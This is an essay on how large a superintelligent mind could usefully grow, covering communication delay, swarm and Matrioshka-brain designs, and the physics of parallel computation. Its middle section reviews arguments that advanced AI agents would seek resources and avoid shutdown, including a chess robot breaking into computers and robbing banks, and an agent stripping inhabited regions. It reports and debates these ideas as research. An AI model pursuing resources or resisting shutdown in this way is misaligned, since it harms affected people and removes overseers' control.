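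Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind search takes about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about five hundred. Scattered hardware could help with either safe, since its parts could split up the combinations or take a dial each. It would do badly on a safe where work on each dial can't start until the previous dial's correct setting is known, because the result for each dial would have to travel between the parts before the search could continue.

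Curtis and colleagues propose a layered design for a swarm around a black hole. Fast controllers would sit near the energy collectors and radiators, a handful of coordinators would serve each orbiting ring, and a global layer would synchronise the swarm if the mind needed to act as one. The slow layers would gradually shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones, which would supply the raw computation. The swarm could also beam energy to a few compact, heavily cooled cores within the larger mind, which would run long chains of dependent steps.

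Their rule for the software is "map locally, reduce rarely". In cluster programming, "map" means that each machine processes its own share of the data, and "reduce" means that the machines then combine their results. The time lost depends mostly on how often they combine them. In a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, a message takes 33 minutes to cross and return. If every node stops work for that long once a day, the swarm loses about 2 per cent of its time, or less than 0.1 per cent if they stop once a month. In the workshop's one-parsec swarm, a round trip between centre and edge takes 6.5 years, so the nodes would have to work for about a century between pauses to keep the loss near 6 per cent. They need not stop at all if they can keep working with outdated information.

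Orbiting nodes also change neighbours, so two parts of a program that started close together can drift apart. Curtis and colleagues suggest that each node could keep passing its data to the node behind it, so that the data would stay in place while the hardware moved. This would use a significant share of the swarm's power.

Evolutionary search suits these conditions. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and recombines the best. Each region of the swarm could run its own population and exchange candidates when orbits bring nodes close together. If a node fails, the search continues elsewhere, and distant regions are likely to try different solutions. Returns would still diminish without any delay. If each of a million independent searches has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. A second million raises it to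 86 per cent.

The workshop report also describes a mixture of experts, in which many specialised submodels work in parallel and a gate routes each problem among them. In a swarm the gate could be local, and an expert might run for a long time without outside input before a scheduled update. This reduces communication because the experts do not all need to know the same things. But Curtis and colleagues concede that it is not ideal for anyone who wants a single coherent mind rather than a loose ecosystem of agents, which they call an incoherent mind.

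So far the architecture is a proposal from a two-day discussion. The participants are considering a simulator that would model hardware, algorithms, power and delay together. Until someone builds one, there is little evidence of how well the layers would work together.

### Carrying data instead of beaming it

A swarm that rarely combines its results may have a lot of data to move when it does. An orbiting courier of the kind that Curtis and colleagues describe matches a radio link when its load is

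I = 2πC√(R³/GM),

where C is the link's capacity in bits per second, R is the radius of the orbit, M is the mass of the black hole and G is the gravitational constant. Everything after C is multiplied by 2π to give the time of one orbit, so the courier breaks even if the link would need a full orbit to send the same data.

An orbit at the edge of the workshop's one-parsec swarm lasts about 9.4 × 10¹¹ seconds. A link would have to carry 8.6 gigabits per second to send the zettabyte that Curtis and colleagues give as the break-even load in that time. At one gigabit per second, the break-even load would be 0.12 zettabytes.

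Either load would take up very little space. Sandberg quotes an estimate that molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, so a zettabyte would fit in less than two cubic centimetres. A courier carrying a cubic metre of this memory would deliver about 600,000 times as much data as the 8.6-gigabit link could send during the trip.

Couriers raise throughput but worsen latency. A courier that needs a full orbit takes about nine thousand times as long as light takes to go from the centre to the edge. Even at the break-even load, the link would be better for many purposes, because its first data arrive after 3.3 years, while the courier delivers nothing until it arrives. A courier at a tenth of the speed of light would cover the parsec in 33 years, and its break-even load would fall to about an exabyte, a thousandth of a zettabyte. But it would need roughly 20,000 times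 the kinetic energy of a courier moving at the swarm's orbital speed of about 200 kilometres per second.

Research on interstellar communication supports physically carrying data over long distances. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that a beam's data rate falls with the square of the distance because the beam spreads out, whereas a courier's falls only in proportion to distance. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) found that probes can beat light on both bandwidth and energy per bit, unless the receiver uses a star's gravity as a lens. The probes' advantage reaches orders of magnitude over thousands of light-years. *Inscribed Matter Communication* (2016) cites an estimate that carried data could be about 10¹⁵ times as energy-efficient as radio over 10,000 light-years.

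Those distances are thousands of times the radius of the workshop's swarm. The swarm's many nodes could also relay a beam in short hops, so couriers would probably have a smaller advantage there. But the nodes sometimes pass close to one another. *Inscribed Matter Communication* notes that mobile networks can carry more if they hold non-urgent messages until the sender and receiver are near each other, perhaps near enough to swap storage devices.

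Curtis and colleagues would use both methods, with radio or light for short urgent messages and couriers for bulk data. This suits a layered mind, whose top level needs summaries more than complete records. Combining the two methods does not speed up a chain of dependent steps that runs back and forth across the swarm.

### One planet or a swarm around a star

If a large mind can tolerate delay, it has no strong reason to be one solid body. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury declared the Jupiter brain obsolete in July 1999 because a body the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting. Its replacement was the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, which consists of layers of computers around a star, each running on the waste heat of the hotter layer inside it. Bradbury estimated that such a brain could use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy, compared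 with about 30 per cent for a single layer. Most messages would go inward, where the paths are shorter, while heat would flow outward to slower layers.

Bradbury granted that a Jupiter brain might be the fastest way to solve a limited set of problems, but thought the nested design was best for the largest ones. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Goals*, also doubted that anyone would build a brain the size of Jupiter without a strong need for very fast and dense communication. Sandberg thought a cluster of asteroid-sized systems was more likely, and would be harder for an enemy to destroy.

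Sandberg's review sketches one machine of each type. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, and Uranos is a swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star. Both take one step per picosecond, a trillionth of a second.

| | Zeus (one body) | Uranos (swarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 10²⁵ kg | 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg |
| Processing nodes | 5 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁹ |
| Typical internal delay | 0.03 seconds | 660 seconds |
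| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ |

Uranos, a swarm, has about twenty times as many nodes as Zeus and roughly the same number per kilogram, but its messages take about 20,000 times as long. Its main advantage is in erasing bits, which uses energy and produces heat. It can erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits per second as Zeus. (Sandberg gives a factor of 10²², which does not match the figures for the two designs.) Zeus would have to rely mostly on reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

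Even Zeus is not a synchronised machine. Its nodes are about 0.3 millimetres wide so that light can cross one in a single step. Each node has around a hundred links, but only about one goes to a distant part of the sphere. Sandberg suggests combining the designs by having the swarm do the processing while bodies like Zeus orbit outside it as archives.

Later physics has undermined the energy argument for nesting. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how many operations a star's light can support if each operation erases a bit. Under ideal conditions, a layer that receives radiation at temperature T₁ and gives off heat at a lower temperature T₂ can compute at a rate proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. Put an inner layer at temperature T₁ between a star at temperature T₀ and an outer layer at temperature T₂, and the total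 is

(1/T₁ − 1/T₀) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T₀.

The inner layer's temperature cancels out, so the outer layer alone could do just as much computing. If the engines that supply the power are less than ideal, inner layers reduce the total amount of computing.

Wright's result is evidence against nested layers, but it does not support the Jupiter brain, because the single outer layer would have to be a swarm. A rigid shell around a star is unstable. The calculation also leaves out delay, so an inner layer might still be worth having for its quicker answers. Wright found that the best use of mass is generally a small, hot swarm close to the star, which would also shorten the delays.

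### Which decisions can wait

A large mind with quick parts might still be useless as a whole if its top level always decides too late. Research on human reflexes offers a way to tell when that would happen. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) had people steer along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. A mountain biker can see bends coming but not bumps, so slow, accurate planning can handle the bends while fast, rough reflexes handle the bumps.

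The subjects faced bumps alone, bends alone, and both together. Their errors with both did not differ significantly from the sum of their errors with each alone, which suggests that the reflexes and the planning work largely separately. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) shows that, in a simplified model of this kind of steering, the best possible design combines a slow but accurate planner with a fast but inaccurate reflex.

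In the model that Nakahira and colleagues use, the delay that matters is

T = signalling delay + internal delay − advance warning.

If the warning is longer than the other two delays combined, T is negative and lateness causes no error. A decision can therefore wait for the top level if the mind sees the need for it early enough to cover the round trip and the top level's thinking time.

By this test, a planet-sized mind could refer nearly everything on a human timescale to its top level, since a round trip across the Earth takes less than a tenth of a second. In a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, the lower levels might have to handle anything with less than about half an hour's warning. In the one-parsec swarm, the threshold is 6.5 years, the time for a round trip between centre and edge.

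Many of that swarm's problems would develop much more slowly. Curtis and colleagues expect construction to take tens of thousands of years. Radiation and winds from the black hole's surroundings could completely erode unprotected panels in less than a million years. Without steering, collisions could wreck a swarm within a few orbits, but at one parsec a few orbits last about 100,000 years. The centre could exchange messages with the edge about 4,500 times per orbit, often enough to plan repairs or move a star. Nearby nodes would have to handle dodging individual pieces of debris.

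A very large mind may need to respond faster to other minds than to nature. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, agreed that "getting larger has diminishing returns on investment", and distinguished the speed of thought needed to survive in an environment from the speed needed among peers. The universe changes very slowly compared with such a mind, so a solitary one could think slowly or even suspend itself for long periods. A compact rival of the kind Takahashi describes might attack with almost no warning. The large mind's lower levels could respond at once under standing instructions, but only if the top level had foreseen that type of attack and sent the instructions in time.

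Growth makes the top level slower without slowing the levels below it. When a swarm doubles in width, its round-trip time also doubles, so its top level can no longer make decisions that come with more warning than the old round-trip time but less than the new one. For a swarm around a star, this means losing decisions with about half an hour to an hour of warning, few of which may be important. For the one-parsec swarm, it means losing decisions with 6.5 to 13 years of warning, which could include how to respond to a rival's approach.

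## The case for acquiring matter even when returns fall steeply

A mind can own matter that it does not think with. It could keep its core in a small box and use a distant planet as a fuel store, a fortress or a home for other minds. A limit on the useful size of one mind therefore does not determine how much matter that mind would want.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that a very large intelligence would want a great deal of matter. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) names the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and holds that having more of them helps with almost any goal. The standard example is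 a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It could search more moves with more computing power and hire tutors with more money, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that early acquisition is better than late, because the owner can use the resources for longer and keep others from taking them. Since most resources are in space, this is also a reason to explore space. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a system should divide resources among its parts so that the last unit given to each part adds the same amount to the system's expected success. If another tonne of computing substrate would do more for the backups than for the core, it should go to the backups. So when returns fall in one use, matter goes to another, and the owner has a reason to stop acquiring only when even the best remaining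 use doesn't justify the effort and resources needed to acquire more.

### Cheap acquisition

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalises Omohundro's point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) will often have reasons to pursue the same means. One might still expect a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) with no rivals to stop acquiring matter at some modest level, once it had enough hardware to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world.

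Bostrom rejects this for two reasons. With mature technology, an agent could use almost any matter and energy for almost any goal. Getting more would also take far fewer resources once the agent could build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves using material they find. One successful probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there.

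The resources needed to reach new matter determine when an agent should stop, because it should keep acquiring as long as the next addition is worth more than the resources used to get it. Suppose returns fall so steeply that the nth star system is worth only 1/n² as much as the first. The tenth is then worth 1 per cent of the first, and the thousandth a millionth. If reaching each system uses resources worth 1 per cent of the first system's value, the agent should stop at ten. If it uses only a trillionth, the agent should go on to a million.

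A self-copying probe changes the sum again. The agent pays once, and the probe's descendants pay for the rest of the journey out of what they find. In the same example, all the systems after the tenth are together worth about 9.5 per cent of the first, although none of them is worth even 1 per cent. The agent should launch if a single probe costs less than 9.5 per cent. (Discounting the future need not change this, according to Bostrom, because it shrinks the cost of a later probe along with the value of what the probe finds.)

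Even an agent that cares only about its home planet would have a reason to expand, because it could use the extra matter to plan better for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Bostrom thinks this expansion could continue indefinitely "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns".

### Uses that tolerate delay

Bostrom's list of uses includes running the superintelligence faster. The delay argument applies in full to this use, because distant hardware cannot speed up a chain of dependent steps. Most of the other uses need few or no messages.

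The simplest reason to acquire more matter is to run for longer. A second store of fuel as large as the first doubles the time a mind can run at a given rate, so the returns need not fall, apart from the energy used to transport the fuel. The second store can take a thousand years to arrive if the first lasts longer than that.

An agent could also create more minds, or whole simulated civilisations, each running on its own local hardware. Separate worlds would not need to exchange messages, unlike the uploads that Mark Grant imagined sharing one reality in a Jupiter brain. If the agent values the number of such lives, the billionth star system could be worth as much to it as the first. An agent that wants only a few varied worlds would see returns fall much sooner.

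Distance is an advantage for backups. Omohundro points out that damage is usually confined to one place, so systems have a reason to scatter their copies. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing everything is 1 per cent with one copy, 0.01 per cent with two and 0.0001 per cent with three. Each added copy reduces the risk by a hundredth as much as the one before, but the benefit never reaches zero. A fire would probably destroy all the copies in one building. A copy a hundred light-years away would survive, but it would lack the last century of memories.

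Defences can also benefit from distance. If an outpost ten light-years from home sees an attacker pass at half the speed of light, its warning reaches home ten years before the attacker does. At 90 per cent of the speed of light the margin shrinks to about 13 months, and the outpost might do better to fight than to send a warning.

Delay matters more in planning for a small home region. A computer a thousand light-years away can help only with decisions that can wait two thousand years for a reply, or with problems that the agent sent out long before. But an agent protecting a planet for billions of years would have some decisions and problems like these.

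So Henson and Cannell's view of how large a mind would be and Bostrom's view of how much matter it would want could both be right. A mind the size of a desktop computer might have good reasons to use a galaxy, even though most of the galaxy would never take part in its thinking.

### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

An agent with a modest goal may still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification.

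Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it has succeeded and 0 if it has not, starts out 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and corrects 90 per cent of any remaining error with each round of checking. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. However many rounds it runs, the total gain stays below one percentage point. But an agent that maximises expected utility takes the best option available, however slight its advantage, so it would still choose another check over doing nothing.

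This holds only if, as Bostrom states, the action has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility. Even a very small downside violates that condition. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a paperclip beyond repair, the fourth round is still worthwhile because it gains about nine in a million. The fifth would gain less than one in a million, so the agent should stop at four. A mild wish to leave the rest of the universe alone would also give the agent a reason to stop once the gains became small enough.

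Another way out is to build an agent that does not maximise. Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", or accept any plan that passes some threshold. A satisficer that accepts a 99 per cent chance of success would not need to check its paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this makes it safe, because building a powerful maximiser to do the job would also pass the threshold.

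### How fast the resources arrive

If probes spread outward at a steady speed, they fill a growing sphere and reach new territory at its surface. In Bostrom's account, the rate at which the agent gains resources therefore rises roughly with the sphere's surface area, which grows as the square of the time since launch. If resources are evenly spread, expanding for a thousand times as long brings in a billion times as much in total.

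Real resources are lumpy, and Bostrom expects the rate to change with the scale:

| Stage | Rate of gain |
|---|---|
| Home planet | roughly t² |
| Nearby planets and stars | irregular spurts |
| The disc of the Milky Way | roughly t |
| Nearby galaxies | irregular spurts |
| Regions where galaxies are evenly spread | roughly t² |
| Galactic superclusters | spurts, then roughly t² again |
| The farthest reachable regions | falls to zero |

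In the Milky Way, the rate grows only in proportion to t because the galaxy is flat. Once the probes have spread through its full thickness, they find new stars only around the rim of the region they have reached. The rate finally falls because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach.

These rates describe growth in matter, and the benefit could grow far more slowly. In the prediction problems Takahashi describes, a billion times as much hardware might handle only about thirty more variables. That is a small gain from most of a galaxy's matter, but it could still justify launching one probe.

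### Where Bostrom expects acquisition to stop

Bostrom's argument is mainly about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, and it assumes that probes require few resources. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to reach distant matter efficiently or turn it into something useful. Competitors of similar power can also make expansion not worthwhile, since they may have taken everything within reach before a late starter begins. Bostrom concedes that nobody fully understands how an agent should act when it is unsure whether powerful rivals exist.

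Even a singleton might decline to build a technology. It might have a very high discount rate, a final value that forbids the technology, or an old commitment not to develop it. It might also fear that the technology would threaten its stability, as a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels. Self-copying probes seem especially likely to raise that fear, since they would operate for thousands of years, too far away to correct quickly.

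These exceptions matter for the dispute about size because Takahashi's case for compact minds concerns rivals racing to predict one another, while Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition is strongest when there are no rivals.

### A model of resource-seeking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the argument mathematically. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. The agent's resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and picks the strategy with the highest total value across regions.

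A "cheap lunch" is a strategy for one region that gives back everything it borrows and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually repay the energy that went into making them. A "free lunch" needs no borrowed resources at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

1. Suppose the agent does not care about a region's state, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources that some best strategy leaves spare. Then at least one best strategy takes new resources from the region.
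2. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, but its states differ in value by at most Δu, the second result still holds as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than Δu.

They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and weights some regions more than others. It can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently but releases one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. If a region the agent does not care about has ten bits, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns at least nine of the ten. If the agent does care about the region, it leaves at most one bit there at 0 and sets the others to 1 or burns them. In both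 cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked the old arrangement would lose it.

The proofs are short, and the authors say they are meant to be unsurprising. The results depend almost entirely on the assumptions about resources. The model assumes that extra resources add options and never do harm, so it leaves out Gunther's κ, the overhead of keeping every pair of parts consistent. It also assumes that whatever the agent extracts from one region is available in any other at the next step, so it has no built-in penalty for distance. The second theorem applies only if the resources allow a better result somewhere, and whether a distant planet would improve a mind's thinking at all is still in doubt. The model shows that an agent will take useful matter when doing so takes little effort, but estimating how useful the next kilogram would be requires other evidence.

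Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is idealised in other ways. The agent is in effect omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, and the model handles rivals only if the agent can predict them.

The model does help answer the common objection that the universe is so rich in resources that a powerful agent would leave the Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with plenty elsewhere, the agent would do so only if it found that stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but by the same marginal argument, an agent could still want that billionth if taking it required few resources and the agent had no reason to refrain.

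### How strong the motive is

The researcher Katja Grace, playing devil's advocate, objected that even if more matter helps with most goals, this doesn't establish how large a share of possible agents would seek resources, or how strongly they would want them compared with the alternatives. Becoming more intelligent also looks useful for almost any goal, yet adults devote little effort to it because other efforts usually achieve more. Grace added that the agents people build may differ from the idealised agents in theory. An agent made from a rough copy of human values might accept resources only if it could get them by certain means.

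Probes require few resources, which partly answers this. Even a weak motive is enough if acquiring matter takes almost no resources. If it takes significant resources, the answer depends on quantities that Bostrom does not supply.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection to the formal results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishing the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. A third claim, that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future, is stronger still.

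The objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares is that an agent with no concern for a region will obviously treat it badly, but their theorems leave open whether real agents would lack that concern. The weight an agent places on each region is an input to the model. If designers gave the human region a high weight, the agent would tend to move resources into it from elsewhere. Thorstad also suggests giving agents an aversion to risk or bounded utilities, which cap how much any outcome can be worth.

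The paperclip agent keeps checking even though its utility can never exceed 1, so a bound on utility does not guarantee that an agent will stop. But a bound does make the later gains tiny, so almost any other concern can outweigh them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list two ways to avoid the danger, which are choosing a better goal and not building powerful maximisers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to give an agent the right goal, which their theorems do not address.

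Thorstad's examples also involve taking things from others. Someone who would never rob a bank might still pick up a coin in an empty street, and as far as anyone knows, most of the matter in Bostrom's argument would belong to nobody. Concern about harming others would therefore give an agent little reason to leave a lifeless star system alone.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, on which most later theorems build. They consider every way of reassigning an agent's rewards among the states of its world, and prove that in most cases the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, so under most assignments of reward it does at least as well by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces that single state with "Dreamland", a large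 network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that in most cases the agent does at least as well by going in. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike and value them accordingly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting options on which the original argument rests.

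Dreamland also poses a problem for the case for acquisition. A million similar star systems add a vast number of options, but an agent might regard most of them as more of the same.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that if one situation widens that range in every direction compared with another, an agent with randomly generated goals will almost certainly prefer it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. All-purpose resources such as energy fit this description only with what Tarsney calls "quite a bit of idealization", because real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

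Two kinds of power can also be impossible to rank without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one does better with the first option, which guarantees success, than with the second, which gives it an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies agents with random desires and finds only some biases, including biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping the desires they already have.

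Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and to predict much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires the agent to give up other things it wants. These limits match Bostrom's own exceptions. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when it has a small chance of success and a lot to lose by failing, so Grace's demand for quantities still has no general answer.

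## How much distant hardware can contribute before a deadline

How much a distant planet adds to a mind's thinking depends on how long the mind can wait for an answer. Suppose a question arises at the centre of a very large ball of computing substrate, and the mind needs the answer there within a time T. The question takes r/c to reach a processor at distance r, where c is the speed of light, and the result takes another r/c to come back. The processor therefore has only

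T − 2r/c

in which to work. Its contribution falls in a straight line with distance and reaches zero at cT/2, where the round trip uses up all the time.

The total comes from adding up thin shells around the centre. A shell of radius r and thickness dr has a volume of 4πr² dr. If each unit of volume performs q operations per second, the whole ball performs

∫ q(T − 2r/c) 4πr² dr = πqc³T⁴/24

operations, with r running from 0 to cT/2. The same ball would perform πqc³T⁴/6 if every part could work for the full time, so on average the matter within reach spends a quarter of the time on the question.

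A one-second deadline gives a ball about 150,000 kilometres in radius, with roughly ten times the volume of Jupiter.

| Distance from centre | Time left for work there | Share of the matter inside | Share of the work done inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 km | 0.9 seconds | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 37,500 km | 0.75 seconds | 1.6% | 5% |
| 75,000 km | 0.5 seconds | 12.5% | 31% |
| 112,500 km | 0.25 seconds | 42% | 74% |
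| 135,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 73% | 95% |
| 150,000 km | none | 100% | 100% |

The outermost 15,000 kilometres hold 27 per cent of the matter and do 5 per cent of the work. Hardware closer to the centre loses less to delay. An Earth-sized computer answering a question posed at its centre loses only about 3 per cent of its capacity to delay if it has a second to answer, and 32 per cent if it has a tenth of a second. With a hundredth of a second, signals can't reach most of the planet and return in time, so the computer does about 0.3 per cent of the work it could do without delay.

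The total work rises with the fourth power of the deadline, T, so doubling the deadline allows sixteen times as much work. Eight times as much matter comes within reach, and it works for twice as long on average. This holds only while there is more matter to reach. Once the deadline is long compared with the time light takes to cross the machine, work grows only in proportion to T. A flat machine gains less from a longer deadline, because the matter within reach grows more slowly in a disc than in a ball. Its total work rises with T³, and the hardware within reach works for a third of the deadline on average.

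The fourth power has been in the computer science literature since Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, considered processors spread through space at a fixed density. As Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, restate the result, a three-dimensional machine needs a time of at least

max(I^(1/3), K^(1/3), W^(1/4)),

up to a constant factor, for a problem with I inputs, K outputs and W operations. The cube roots are there because inputs and outputs take up space, and signals have to cross that space. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* compares this with a flat chip, where the fourth root becomes a cube root. A trillion operations would need at least about 10,000 steps on an unlimited flat machine and 1,000 in a solid one.

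The deadline formula assumes a short question and a short answer. Prada and Mali derive a stricter bound for problems whose data must all be inside the machine at once. The bound is stricter because data can enter only through the machine's surface, which grows more slowly than its volume. The minimum time for n bits is then proportional to the square root of n instead of its cube root, so a trillion bits need at least a million steps instead of 10,000.

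### Starting before the question arrives

Distant matter is more useful if it already has the question when the clock starts. Only the answer has to travel, so a processor at distance r can work for T − r/c, and the ball extends to cT. Integrating as before gives

πqc³T⁴/3

operations, eight times as many. The ball has twice the radius and eight times the volume, while average use is still a quarter. With a one-second deadline it is 300,000 kilometres in radius, not quite enough to reach the Moon.

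Starting earlier helps more. If every part begins work a time H before the question would have arisen, T in the formula becomes T + H. With an hour's notice, matter farther away than Jupiter is from the Sun could contribute to an answer.

Preparing is harder when a mind has notice but does not know which question it will face. It could divide its hardware among the possibilities. In an unlimited ball of substrate, preparing for a hundred questions takes only about 3.2 times as long as preparing for one, because the usable computation grows with the fourth power of the time available and 3.2⁴ is roughly 100. A planet-sized machine with no further matter to draw on can prepare only about 3,600 one-second answers in an hour. Twelve independent yes-or-no uncertainties produce 4,096 combinations, more than the machine could prepare for in that time.

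Anticipation therefore favours large machines when there are few possibilities to prepare for, or when most of the computation is common to all of them. It helps little against a rival with thousands of plausible moves, unless the machine can rule out most of them early. The prepared answers must also be stored close enough to the machine's centre to be retrieved in time.

### What Amdahl's law leaves out

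The deadline formula assumes that the work divides perfectly. Amdahl's law allows for work that can't be divided, but leaves out distance. If a job takes 100 seconds on one processor and one second of it has to run in sequence, a hundred processors finish it in 1.99 seconds and a million in about 1.0001.

Amdahl's law gives the same speedup whether a million processors share a building or fill a ball as wide as the Moon's orbit. In the ball, the farthest processors need 2.6 seconds to receive a request from the center and reply, so a short enough job would finish sooner without them. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) points out that the textbook formula assumes passing messages and waiting for other processors take no time. Amdahl mentioned such overheads in 1967, and other people wrote the formula later.

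Preparata (1995), in *Should Amdahl's Law be repealed?*, went further and argued that the law has no fundamental character. According to Preparata, research on algorithms has shown that most problems can run in parallel, and the law applies, trivially, only to a class of problems that seem inherently serial. That may be too dismissive, since a mind could well face such problems. But the argument does mean that nobody can calculate the limit on a large intelligence from one fixed serial fraction.

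*Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) accounts for distance within the machine. It models a computer as a smooth substance with a fixed amount of processing, memory and bandwidth per unit of volume. The time for a job is the sum of the times needed to do the arithmetic, to move data in from external memory, and for signals to cross the part of the machine in use. Making the machine larger shortens the arithmetic time but lengthens the crossing time. The crossing time takes the place of the serial part in Amdahl's law, but it grows with the machine.

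Each job therefore has a best machine size, and a mind with more hardware than that finishes the job sooner by leaving some of it idle. If a solid machine does a fixed amount of arithmetic and signals must cross it once, the job finishes soonest when the crossing takes three times as long as the arithmetic. The processors are then busy for a quarter of the time, as in the deadline calculation. The time at the best size rises with the fourth root of the work, so a job ten thousand times as large takes ten times as long when each job runs on a machine of the best size for it.

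### Why long links stop helping

Many theoretical results on parallel computing seem to allow far greater speed-ups than Fisher's bound permits. *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature* (Vitanyi, 1986) discusses a proposal for finding the shortest route through a set of cities with a binary tree of processors. The processor at the root passes the problem down, each processor at the tips tries one route, and the answers come back up. A tree with n levels of branching can try 2ⁿ routes, apparently in a time proportional to n.

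Vitanyi objects that 2ⁿ processors take up space. Suppose each occupies a cubic millimetre. With n at 100, they fill a ball slightly larger than the Earth, and light takes 0.022 seconds to travel from its centre to its edge. With n at 200, the same trip takes 7.7 years. Doubling the number of levels from 100 to 200 therefore multiplies the travel time by ten billion.

The theorists had counted serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. It measures how well a problem divides, but Vitanyi thought it a poor guide to speed "if by 'time' we mean time". Similarly, Prada and Mali define a class of problems based on physical limits. It matches a standard class that theorists consider easy to run in parallel only when space has infinitely many dimensions.

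Clever wiring doesn't get around this. In a network called a hypercube, each of 2ⁿ processors has links to n others, and a message can get from any processor to any other in at most n hops. Vitanyi proved that the average link must be at least 7R/(16n) long, where R is the radius of the smallest ball that could hold the processors. In the Earth-sized example, that is 29 kilometres, which light takes 98 microseconds to cover. A processor with nanosecond steps completes 98,000 steps in that time.

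In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) concluded that once engineers reach the limits set by the speed of light and the size of devices, the only kind of machine that keeps scaling is a grid of modules linked only to their neighbours. Each module is limited in size and internally synchronised. Sandberg's Zeus, with its tiny nodes and mostly short links, comes close to this design.

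They also concluded that latency can't be hidden indefinitely. Engineers hide latency by giving a processor other work while it waits for data. This works well in ordinary machines, but it needs enough links to carry all the pending requests. A cube of a billion processors has a thousand along each edge. If each processor sends one request per step to a random partner, half of the requests have to cross the middle of the cube, where only a million links between neighbours fit. If each link carries one message each way per step, clearing one round of requests takes 250 steps. A cube ten times as wide needs 2,500. Giving each processor more tasks to do while it waits would lengthen the queue without clearing requests any faster.

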